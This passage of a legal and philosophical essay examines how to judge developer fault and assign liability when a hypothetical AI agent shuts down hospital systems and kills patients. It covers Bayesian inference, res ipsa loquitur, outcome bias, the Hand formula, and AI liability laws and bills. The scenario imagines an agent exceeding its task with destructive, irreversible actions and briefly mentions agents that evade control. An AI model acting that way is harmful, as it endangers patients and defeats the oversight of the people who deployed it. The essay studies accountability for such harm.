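Suppose that 10% of developers are reckless and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. For careful developers, the chance is 0.1%. Out of 10,000 developers, the 1,000 reckless ones cause about 10 catastrophes a year and the 9,000 careful ones cause about 9. Knowing only that a developer caused one of those 19 catastrophes raises the probability that it is reckless from 10% to 10 in 19, or about 53%.

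Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds that a suspicion is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. If the odds that a developer is reckless start at 1 to 9, and reckless developers are ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as other developers, then a catastrophe raises those odds to 10 to 9.

A catastrophe is weaker evidence of fault when the technology is harder to control. If careful developers instead have a 0.8% chance of causing one, they cause 72 of the 82 catastrophes, and a catastrophe raises the probability that its developer was reckless only from 10% to about 12%.

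The starting figure also matters. If only 1% of developers were reckless, a catastrophe would raise the probability that the developer responsible was reckless to just 9%, even with the original tenfold difference in risk. Nobody knows any of these numbers for AI. Aviation investigators can learn from decades of crashes, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, with no comparable record.

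Even the 53% probability of recklessness would barely meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", and a prosecutor who relied on it would accuse nine careful developers for every ten reckless ones. Ten years without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence. It would lower the probability of recklessness only from 10% to about 9%, because most reckless developers would also avoid a catastrophe for that long.

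### When the accident speaks for itself

Courts have long made a similar inference. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and injured a pedestrian. An English judge remarked that there are cases of which one can say *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", where the accident alone is evidence of negligence. The New York State courts' *Res Ipsa Loquitur (Inference of Negligence in Civil Proceedings)* gives three conditions:

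- The event is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't occur unless someone is negligent.
- Something in the defendant's exclusive control caused it.
- No voluntary action by the injured person contributed to it.

If the plaintiff shows all three, a New York jury may infer negligence but doesn't have to. California instead presumes negligence until the defendant produces evidence against it. According to Justia's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines*, the plaintiff must then prove negligence without the presumption.

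*Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Kaye, 1979) points out a problem with the first condition, which is that some accidents are rare whether or not anyone is careless. In *Brannon v. Wood*, a man went into hospital to have a tumor removed and came out paralysed from the waist down. The Oregon Supreme Court said the test was whether negligence was the usual cause of such an injury when it did happen, and that the injury's rarity wasn't enough.

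Kaye explains that courts can confuse two comparisons. One is between the chance of an accident with negligence and the chance without it. The other, which is the one that answers the court's question, is between the chance that the defendant was negligent, given that the accident happened, and the chance that he wasn't. In the example where 1% of developers are reckless, a reckless developer is ten times as likely as a careful one to cause a catastrophe, but any particular catastrophe probably came from a careful developer.

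The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, has better wording. Its test, quoted in Twerski's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* (2009), is whether this type of accident "ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence" of people in the defendant's position. The Restatement also drops the requirement of exclusive control.

In the hospital case, the patients clearly did nothing to cause the shutdown, but the other two New York conditions are harder to meet. Jurors have no everyday experience of how often a carefully built agent disables a hospital. New York allows experts to supply that knowledge, but they would need data on how often this happens. Control is also doubtful, because the hospital company gave the agent its access and a technician gave it the task. In a case about a faulty subway escalator, a New York court rejected the inference of negligence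 because any of the roughly 10,000 people who used the station each week might have damaged the escalator. The plaintiff needn't rule out every other cause, but must show that the defendant's negligence is the more probable one.

Twerski adds that the doctrine relies on a generalization about a type of accident and can't show what a particular defendant did. Negligence may cause most plane crashes, for example. If a plane crashed in a storm that could have produced sudden wind shear, the Restatement would let a jury weigh the storm against that generalization. Twerski thinks a judge should hesitate to send such a case to a jury, because "the generalization should lose" to hard evidence. For the careful developer in version D, hard evidence might be a record showing that the technician had overridden a working safeguard.

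In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) is more optimistic about applying the doctrine to machines. In December 2017, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, abandoned a lane change in San Francisco and knocked over a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued, accusing the car itself of driving negligently. Casey argues that nobody has to find a faulty line of code in such a case, because a court can infer who was at fault from the car's detailed records.

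That works well when people already agree on what good performance looks like, as they do for driving. The hospital agent's log might show that it shut down servers its own inventory listed as running ventilators, which would be careless of a human technician. But you couldn't tell version C from version D by reading the log, because both developers built an agent that performed terribly, and they differed in how carefully they had tested it months earlier.

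### Accidents without individual fault

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however careful people are. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and called such events "normal accidents". The theory depends on two properties of a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* describes the first, *interactive complexity*, as the potential for components to interact in unfamiliar and unexpected ways. The second, *tight coupling*, means that trouble in one part spreads easily to distant parts. In a system with both, a major accident becomes almost inevitable over time regardless of safety measures, according to the summary in AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019).

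A hospital network could easily have both properties. The agent might retire an old login server and lock nurses out of the medicine cabinets, which would also stop them from reaching the paper instructions for an outage. Every component would have worked as its designers intended. If most AI catastrophes were like this, careful developers would have nearly as many as reckless ones, and the 12% figure would be closer to the truth than the 53%.

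Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too loosely defined to establish which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'* adds that complexity and coupling can't cause an accident on their own.

Even if Perrow is right, his theory is a weaker defence for a developer than it first appears. Careful operators may delay an "almost inevitable" accident for decades. The theory also draws attention to the earlier decision to connect an unpredictable agent to a tightly coupled hospital. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, not just run it more carefully. A developer who claims that no precaution could have prevented the shutdown must therefore justify releasing the agent. The developer in version D can do so only if the expected benefits were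 large enough.

### Judging the decision by its result

People tend to give outcomes too much weight when they judge decisions, even when they know the relevant odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

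Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Toward the end, the experimenters asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, although they had shown the bias themselves, and one was unsure.

In medical cases, a student might suspect that the physician had extra information. A later experiment with 40 students used simple gambles to remove that possibility. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated the decision to take an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if the gambler won and −6.5 if he lost.

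*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, as a juror would. Ratings of the decision, averaged over versions where the physician or the patient decided, were 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The 44 people who said outcomes should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 and 0.96. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this study as the only replication so far and records it as successful.

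The effect is large, but the replication used a single medical scenario. It also had no group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Most of its participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought that outcomes *should* count.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. If all you know is that a space shuttle has exploded, it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions. The mistake is to keep counting the explosion as evidence against the decision-makers after you have learned everything they knew. Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know the outcome also overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. This matters for any law that depends on whether a harm was foreseeable.

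A court could reduce both biases by giving an expert the developer's test results and release plan without revealing what happened next. That would be hard after a famous disaster, but the expert could review several developers' files with the names removed.

### Moral luck and the size of the blame

Judging how well someone decided is different from judging how much blame they deserve. Baron and Hershey think it often makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, since severity is evidence of how negligent they were. Even when a judge knows what the person knew, a general rule of punishing worse outcomes more may set a clearer precedent. Both reasons are practical, and neither implies that bad luck makes anyone a worse person.

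Nagel used the example of a truck driver to ask whether an outcome can affect how much someone is to blame. He and Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel started from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they control. If that excludes results, it seems to exclude circumstances too. A man who ran a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never taken power. Applied consistently, the principle leaves hardly anything to blame people for, but Nagel was unwilling to give it up.

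Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, who can't know in advance whether he will succeed. A developer who takes a large risk for a medical breakthrough is in a similar position, except that other people bear most of the risk.

Michael Zimmerman replies that luck affects how many things a person is to blame for, but not how blameworthy the person is. On this view, the careless developer in version C is to blame for 60 deaths and an equally careless developer whose agent never reached a hospital is to blame for none, but both deserve the same criticism. Michael Moore thinks bad results in themselves make a person more blameworthy, partly because people feel much guiltier about killing someone than about risking it, and he treats this guilt as evidence of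 what they deserve.

Susan Wolf takes a position in between. She argues that two equally careless drivers are equally blameworthy, but that something would be wrong with a driver who killed a child and felt no worse than the one who didn't. Good people take responsibility for the effects of what they do, even when luck contributed. If the same is true of companies, the developer in version C would owe the families an apology and an honest investigation, which its lucky competitor doesn't owe anyone. That seems right, and it doesn't require judging the developer's character more harshly than the competitor's.

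The outcome-bias experiments are a reason to be wary of Moore's argument. If knowing the outcome distorts people's view of a decision even when they know all the odds, it may also distort their sense of guilt.

### Serious fault with no harm at all

A harmless outcome also doesn't show that nobody did anything seriously wrong. Suppose the malicious developer in version A launches its attack, but a technician restores the hospital network in time. The developer has still attempted murder. Nagel observed that attempted murder usually carries a lower penalty than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. David Lewis compared this practice to a lottery in which everyone who tries to kill takes the same risk of a harsher sentence.

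The Model Penal Code grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, but attempted murder one step lower. It is more lenient about recklessness that causes no harm. If version B's developer ignored explicit warnings and the technician saved everyone, the most obvious charge would be reckless endangerment, which is only a misdemeanor under the Code. In version C there would probably be no crime.

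People judge near misses leniently. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about another nurse's poor work, such as leaving a bed railing down. They held that nurse more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened.

For a regulator, this leniency wastes good evidence, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose reckless developers average one near miss a year and careful developers average one every ten years. If near misses occur independently, two in one year would raise the probability that a developer is reckless from 10% to about 82%, more than a catastrophe did in the earlier example. But a regulator can count only the near misses that somebody recorded, and a careful developer with good monitoring might record more of them than a reckless one that doesn't look for them.

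### Evidence that separates the four developers

The best evidence about fault comes from before the disaster. The table shows what investigators might find in the files of the three developers who didn't want the shutdown.

| Evidence | B: ignored explicit warnings | C: should have noticed | D: took all reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The person who approved the release read them and did nothing | Nobody raised the danger, though it was easy to spot | Staff investigated each one and fixed what they found |
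| Test results | The agent shut down live systems in tests | Nobody tested it on a realistic network | Thorough tests found no such behavior |
| Risk assessment | It described the danger, and managers accepted it without a good reason | It was missing, or copied from a simpler product | It explained why the remaining risk was worth taking |
| The company's own framework | A manager waived a required test, knowing what it was for | Staff overlooked a required step | Staff followed it, or recorded good reasons for departing from it |
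| Earlier incidents | Managers knew of a similar shutdown | Reports were public, but nobody checked them | There were none, or tests showed that the fix worked |

In Version A, by contrast, the developer might have given the agent a list of hospitals to attack, and its staff might have treated a test that shut down live systems as a success.

A single document can be much stronger evidence of recklessness than the disaster itself. Suppose that, among developers whose agents cause a catastrophe, 60% of the reckless ones and 2% of the careful ones have an explicit, unanswered warning in their files. Finding such a warning would raise the probability of recklessness from 53% to 97%, or from 12% to 81% for the technology that is hard to control.

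But the warning has to be specific. Anyone who searches a million messages after a disaster will nearly always find one in which someone says the product isn't ready. If 40% of careful developers had a message like that, finding one would raise the 53% only to about 63%. Investigators should ask who read the warning, what it predicted and how many similar warnings were false alarms. Earlier incidents can also serve as warnings, as the break-ins of 2026 did for the whole industry.

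American courts often treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, so a company's departure from its own framework looks like the simplest evidence of fault. But a framework isn't a statute, although SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs, and Twerski warns against applying even statutes mechanically. In his example, a man breaks the speed limit to get his wife to hospital during a dangerous early labour and hits another car. Twerski would let a jury decide whether the man acted reasonably. A developer that skipped a required waiting period to release an urgent security fix deserves the same consideration.

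Twerski also distinguishes laws that prescribe conduct from laws that only require a result. A law requiring six brake inspections a year specifies what a driver must do, but a law requiring working brakes does not, so even a careful driver can violate it if the brakes fail. Similarly, it is easy to check whether a developer ran a test that its framework required, but much harder to say whether the developer broke a promise to keep risks acceptable.

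Company frameworks contain many promises of the second kind. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about important decisions, including whether to pause development. They gave the 12 frameworks a median overall score of 18% and concluded that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

### Do disclosure duties produce evidence or discourage it?

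One traditional justification for *res ipsa loquitur* is that the injured person often can't get evidence of what went wrong. Allen P. Wilkinson, writing in the *Daily Journal*, cites the California case *Ybarra v. Spangard* for this point. Open Casebook's *Res Ipsa Loquitur* suggests that the doctrine may also push defendants to produce evidence they would otherwise withhold. According to Kaye, even if planes often crashed without negligence, a court might allow an inference of negligence to encourage airlines to install flight recorders.

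Disclosure laws can have the same effect before any lawsuit. SB 53 requires frameworks and risk summaries, which give investigators a dated record of what the company said it would do and which dangers it had considered. The company risks a penalty if it offers false reassurances in these documents.

But a company that expects prosecutors to read its files has a reason to put less in them. If a developer's test reveals a danger and the developer releases the agent anyway, the test can move it from version C to version B, so the law may seem to reward not testing. Managers can also discuss a worrying result by phone instead of in writing. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because SB 53 fines them for breaking their own frameworks and a vague framework is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification,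 though this doesn't show that fear of fines was the cause. They also note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Developers have less incentive to stay ignorant than it may seem, because failing to run an obvious test is itself negligent, and deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them. Legislators could reduce that incentive further by requiring specific tests, which SB 53 mostly doesn't do, and by requiring developers to keep the results. A developer with no results on file would then be breaking the law and couldn't use their absence as a defence.

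Legislators could also limit how courts use some documents. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though courts can still hear the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incident reports would let engineers speculate frankly about causes after an accident. It shouldn't cover warnings and test results from before release, because without them a court would struggle to tell version B from version D.

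## Civil liability that does not depend on intent

The families of the 60 dead patients might win compensation without finding out what the developer knew. Their claims would come under tort law, the branch of civil law that governs when one person must pay for another's injury. In accident cases, liability usually doesn't depend on intent, and sometimes it doesn't depend on carelessness either.

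The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on lawsuits to make AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that American courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented.

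### What the families would have to prove

In a negligence claim, the families would need to show that each of four things is more likely than not:

- The developer owed them reasonable care. Courts readily accept this for physical injury but are reluctant to accept it for purely financial losses, such as the lost income of a pharmacy that depended on the hospitals for customers.
- The developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
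- That lapse caused the deaths, meaning that proper care would probably have prevented them and that they weren't a freakish result of the lapse.
- The families suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The developer can be liable without having wanted the shutdown or even noticed the danger. The developer who ignored warnings (version B) and the one who should have noticed the risk (C) would owe damages, but the one who took all reasonable care (D) would not.

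In a product liability case, the court examines the agent rather than the developer's conduct. The families would have to show that the agent counts as a product, that it was defective when the developer supplied it, and that the defect caused the deaths. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings.

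Design and warning claims are therefore close to negligence claims. The families might point to an alternative design that requires human approval before the agent shuts down any live system. If that safeguard was obvious and easy to add, the developer in version C would probably lose. The developer in version D would answer that it had already adopted every reasonable safeguard.

AI makes it harder to distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. The agent picked up its tendency to shut down hospital servers in training, without anyone designing it to do so. The families could call that a departure from the intended design, which would make even the careful developer liable. The developer would reply that every copy of the agent has the same tendency, whereas a cracked bottle differs from the others on the production line. The developer's reply better fits the usual understanding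 of a manufacturing defect, but that understanding comes from products whose makers specified how they would work.

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, defendants must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of injuries from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble from someone's dynamite. The Restatement (Third) of Torts applies this rule to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. The families would have to prove that the developer carried on such an activity and that it caused the deaths.

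The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 case in Washington State, the noise of blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their kittens. The blasting company wasn't strictly liable, because flying debris, not the fright of nervous animals, makes blasting abnormally dangerous.

It is unclear whether developing frontier AI qualifies. Gilrein (2026), testifying to Rhode Island legislators for the industry group TechNet, objected that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not for developing general-purpose technology. The answer depends largely on which activity a court examines, since millions of people use AI models but only a few companies train the most capable ones. The requirement that a highly significant risk remain after reasonable care is harder to meet, because there isn't yet enough experience to show that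 it does. But a company that has publicly warned that its own technology could cause a catastrophe would find this requirement difficult to contest.

### Calculating what care was reasonable

Negligence depends on what precautions a reasonable developer would take, and a well-known formula exists for deciding that. In 1947 an American appeals court heard a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. When a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, *P* is the size of the reduction.

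Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.4%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $40 million. That $60 million reduction exceeds the cost of the precaution, so omitting the precaution is negligent.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the precaution cut the chance of harm only to 0.7%, it would save $30 million and a reasonable developer could leave it out. The break-even point is 0.6%. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so honest experts could easily disagree about whether the same developer was negligent. In practice, judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done rather than have them do this arithmetic.

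### A developer that cannot pay

The formula counts the whole $10 billion, but a company can't lose more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s and called it the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the developer could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts its expected liability from $50 million to $20 million. That saves the developer $30 million, but the precaution costs $40 million, so it has no financial reason to act, even though the precaution is worth more to society than it costs.

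The table compares the developer's expected costs. It assumes that a court never wrongly finds a careful developer negligent.

| Rule | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay $10 billion | $100 million | $80 million | Take it |
| Strict liability, developer can pay $5 billion | $50 million | $60 million | Skip it |
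| Negligence, can pay $5 billion, victims can always prove fault | $50 million | $40 million | Take it |
| Negligence, can pay $5 billion, victims can prove fault half the time | $25 million | $40 million | Skip it |

For a developer with limited money, negligence can provide a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a careful developer escapes liability. Under negligence, spending $40 million on the precaution removes the whole expected bill of $50 million. The precaution is worthwhile under negligence if the developer can pay $4 billion in damages, whereas under strict liability it would have to be able to pay about $6.7 billion.

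That advantage disappears if fault is hard to prove. The developer that can pay $5 billion saves money by skipping the precaution once the victims' chance of proving negligence drops below 80%. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether it is a worse problem in practice that negligence is hard to prove or that developers can't pay for all the harm they cause, and both problems could be serious with AI.

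Compulsory insurance can help with the second problem. If the law required $10 billion of cover and the insurer charged a fair premium, the developer would take the precaution because it would cut that premium by $60 million. Nuclear liability law works partly on this principle. But the insurer would have to check that the precaution was in place and estimate how much it reduced the risk, and its experts would disagree about the same tenths of a percentage point.

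### Safer releases and fewer releases

Shavell also pointed out that negligence does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. A careful driver who doubles her mileage roughly doubles the danger to pedestrians, but courts don't consider whether the extra driving was worthwhile.

In the example, a developer that takes the precaution still leaves a 0.4% chance of a $10 billion harm, or $40 million in expected harm per release. Suppose each release earns the developer $70 million before it pays for the precaution and $30 million after. Under negligence, it owes nothing for the remaining risk, so it goes ahead with the release, and society is on average $10 million worse off each time. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay in full would expect to lose that $10 million itself, so it wouldn't release.

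A court could apply Hand's formula to the release itself. Cancelling it would cost $30 million in lost profit and prevent $40 million of expected harm, so releasing would be negligent. Courts rarely do this, because they would have to work out the benefits of a whole product instead of the cost of one safeguard.

Those benefits can also reverse the conclusion. If customers would gain $25 million more from each release than they paid for it, each release would be worth $15 million to society, and strict liability would prevent it. So Shavell's point supports strict liability only if the harm that developers don't pay for is greater than the benefit they aren't paid for.

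### Weil's proposal

Some companies and their insurers could pay for a $10 billion harm, but none could pay for a $10 trillion one. Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. In his summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that American law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and because it tightly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation.

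Weil's framework combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a new use of punitive damages, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Courts traditionally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, as in versions A and B. Weil would allow them without malice in smaller cases related to the feared catastrophe, so that a developer pays for uninsurable risks while it still exists.

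A hypothetical example shows how large these awards could be. Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is $1 billion in expected harm, and a 5% chance of causing a related accident with $100 million in damage. Ordinary compensation for the smaller accident would cost the developer $5 million in expectation. The catastrophe would add little to that, because the developer would be bankrupt. To make the developer bear the uncovered $1 billion, a court would have to add $20 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, since 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion.

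Few developers could pay that. But a developer that could pay only $5 billion would still face an expected cost of $250 million from the smaller accident, 50 times the expected cost of compensation alone. So the proposal could improve a developer's incentives considerably without solving the judgment-proof problem.

Punitive damages of $20 billion would be 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards with a ratio above single digits would satisfy the Constitution. The award also depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. If the catastrophe were a tenth as likely, the punitive damages would be $2 billion.

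A subtler objection is that the developer could prevent the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. It might add a filter that stops its agents from shutting down hospitals, without fixing whatever makes them evade control. If the filter halved the chance of the smaller accident and the court still awarded $20 billion, the developer's expected payment would halve, even though a catastrophe would be just as likely. Accidents that might have warned everyone else would also become rarer.

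Weil accepts that this is a potential problem. He would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. In the example, the court would have to decide whether the most cost-effective way to prevent hospital shutdowns was the filter or better training. The test is reasonable, but it requires detailed evidence about alternatives the developer never tried. It also can't be applied to a system that behaves well until the catastrophe, because there would be no smaller harm to sue over.

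### The case against strict liability

Critics of strict liability worry that it would deter too much. If developers pay for every injury but collect only part of the benefit, they may withhold or delay useful systems. Gilrein warned that Rhode Island's bill would make the state a national outlier, which might lead companies to avoid the state. One reply is that a legislature can limit strict liability to the most serious harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, applies strict liability only to frontier developers and only to catastrophic harm. The thresholds for such harm include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

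The limit is looser than it looks, however, because the model bill adds up the casualties attributed to a developer over 12 months. A medical model with 100 million users could plausibly contribute to 100 unrelated deaths in a year while saving many more lives. Its developer would be strictly liable for those deaths and would receive no credit for the lives saved.

Another objection is that strict liability is unfair, because it makes the developer in version D pay although it did nothing wrong. Defenders reply that compensation isn't punishment. Somebody has to bear the losses from the 60 deaths, and the developer, unlike the patients, chose to create the risk and hoped to profit from it. This reply is convincing for compensation but weaker for Weil's punitive damages, which would make a careful developer pay billions for a catastrophe that didn't happen and give the victims of the smaller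 accident far more than they lost. A legislature could send the extra money to a public fund instead, but the developer would still have to pay it.

It is also doubtful that the developer should pay for everyone else's mistakes, such as the hospital company's failure to restrict the agent's access. The model bill exempts companies that deploy an agent from liability under it, and it lets a developer recover part of the cost only from other developers. The families could still sue the hospital company for negligence under existing law, but they would have less reason to do so if the developer could pay in full.

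Under strict liability, the families no longer have to show what careful testing would have involved, but they must still prove that the agent caused the shutdown. If the servers failed an hour after the agent changed their settings, the developer could blame a faulty power supply, and the developer would hold most of the logs that might show the real cause.

Other critics think tort law comes too late. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wanted it mainly to fill gaps until legislators created proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers create risks for other people. Ramakrishnan (2026) has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that relying on liability after the event is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". He wants government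 bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks beforehand.

Weil's approach has an advantage when the developer knows more about its model than any regulator does, because a developer facing the full cost of a disaster has a reason to look for the $40 million precaution, which a regulator would have to discover before requiring it. Ramakrishnan's approach is better suited to harm too large for any company to pay for. The two are compatible, and either would work better if insurers or inspectors checked precautions in advance. Weil writes that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt the risk of catastrophe or the proposals' political prospects, and an award 200 times the size of the loss does look politically difficult.

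### The law in force in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The prohibition took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow. The law doesn't change what victims must prove, and the new rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

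In the hospital case, the developer couldn't use "the agent did it, not us" as a defence, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The families would have to prove negligence or a defect, as before, so the developer in version D would still owe them nothing in negligence.

This leaves a gap when an agent does something terrible even though every human involved was reasonably careful. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

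The European Union went further in 2024, when it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

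The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

An agent that shuts down intensive care units falls well short of the safety people expect, so the families would have a good claim even against the careful developer in version D. The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That is much harder to prove than that one company took reasonable care, and the directive lets member states restrict the defence. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover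 property used exclusively for professional purposes. The hospital company would have to recover most of its $1.4 billion under other laws.

Those other laws differ between member states. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to harmonise them for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

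### Proposals with different fault standards

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and apply different liability standards to different claims. Under the Senate text, a claimant bringing a design claim would have to prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care. The claimant would generally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, though a "manifestly unreasonable" design is a separate ground. Other claims cover inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and systems that were unreasonably dangerous and defective when the developer deployed them. The last is a form of strict liability, but the claimant would still have to prove the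 defect.

The bill would help claimants by letting a jury infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when the harm is of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. Covering earlier harm would benefit people already injured, but it would not deter developers, who can't go back and take precautions.

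Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which she released on October 7, 2026, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft aims to make it easier for third parties to sue. The hospital patients are third parties because they never bought or used the agent.

A New Jersey bill would make a chatbot provider liable for injuries to users even if it had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Even if the hospital agent counted as a chatbot, the patients weren't its users, so the rule would not help their families.

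The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would apply the fault standard to the AI system's conduct. A developer would be liable "regardless of the degree of care" it took, but only if the system did something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.

| Measure | Status | Fault standard | Would the careful developer in version D owe the families? |
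|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | Unchanged, but one defence has gone | No, in negligence |
| Revised EU directive | Applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | A defect, without negligence | Probably, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Reasonable care for design, strict for some defects | Only if they could prove such a defect |
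| CLAIM Act | Draft | Liability despite reasonable care | Yes, if the final text covers this kind of harm |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Bill | Liability to users despite reasonable care | No |
| Rhode Island's H 8052 | Bill | The AI system's conduct, by human standards | Only if a careful human would have acted differently |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Model text | None, once the harm is catastrophic | Yes |

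The model bill would cover the hospital case because the property damage exceeds $1 billion, even though the 60 deaths fall short of its threshold of 100. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also be enough. The bill does not require insurance, so a developer that could pay only $5 billion would still skip the $40 million precaution. But it makes every frontier developer that contributed to the AI model liable for the whole loss, which gives the families more companies to collect from.

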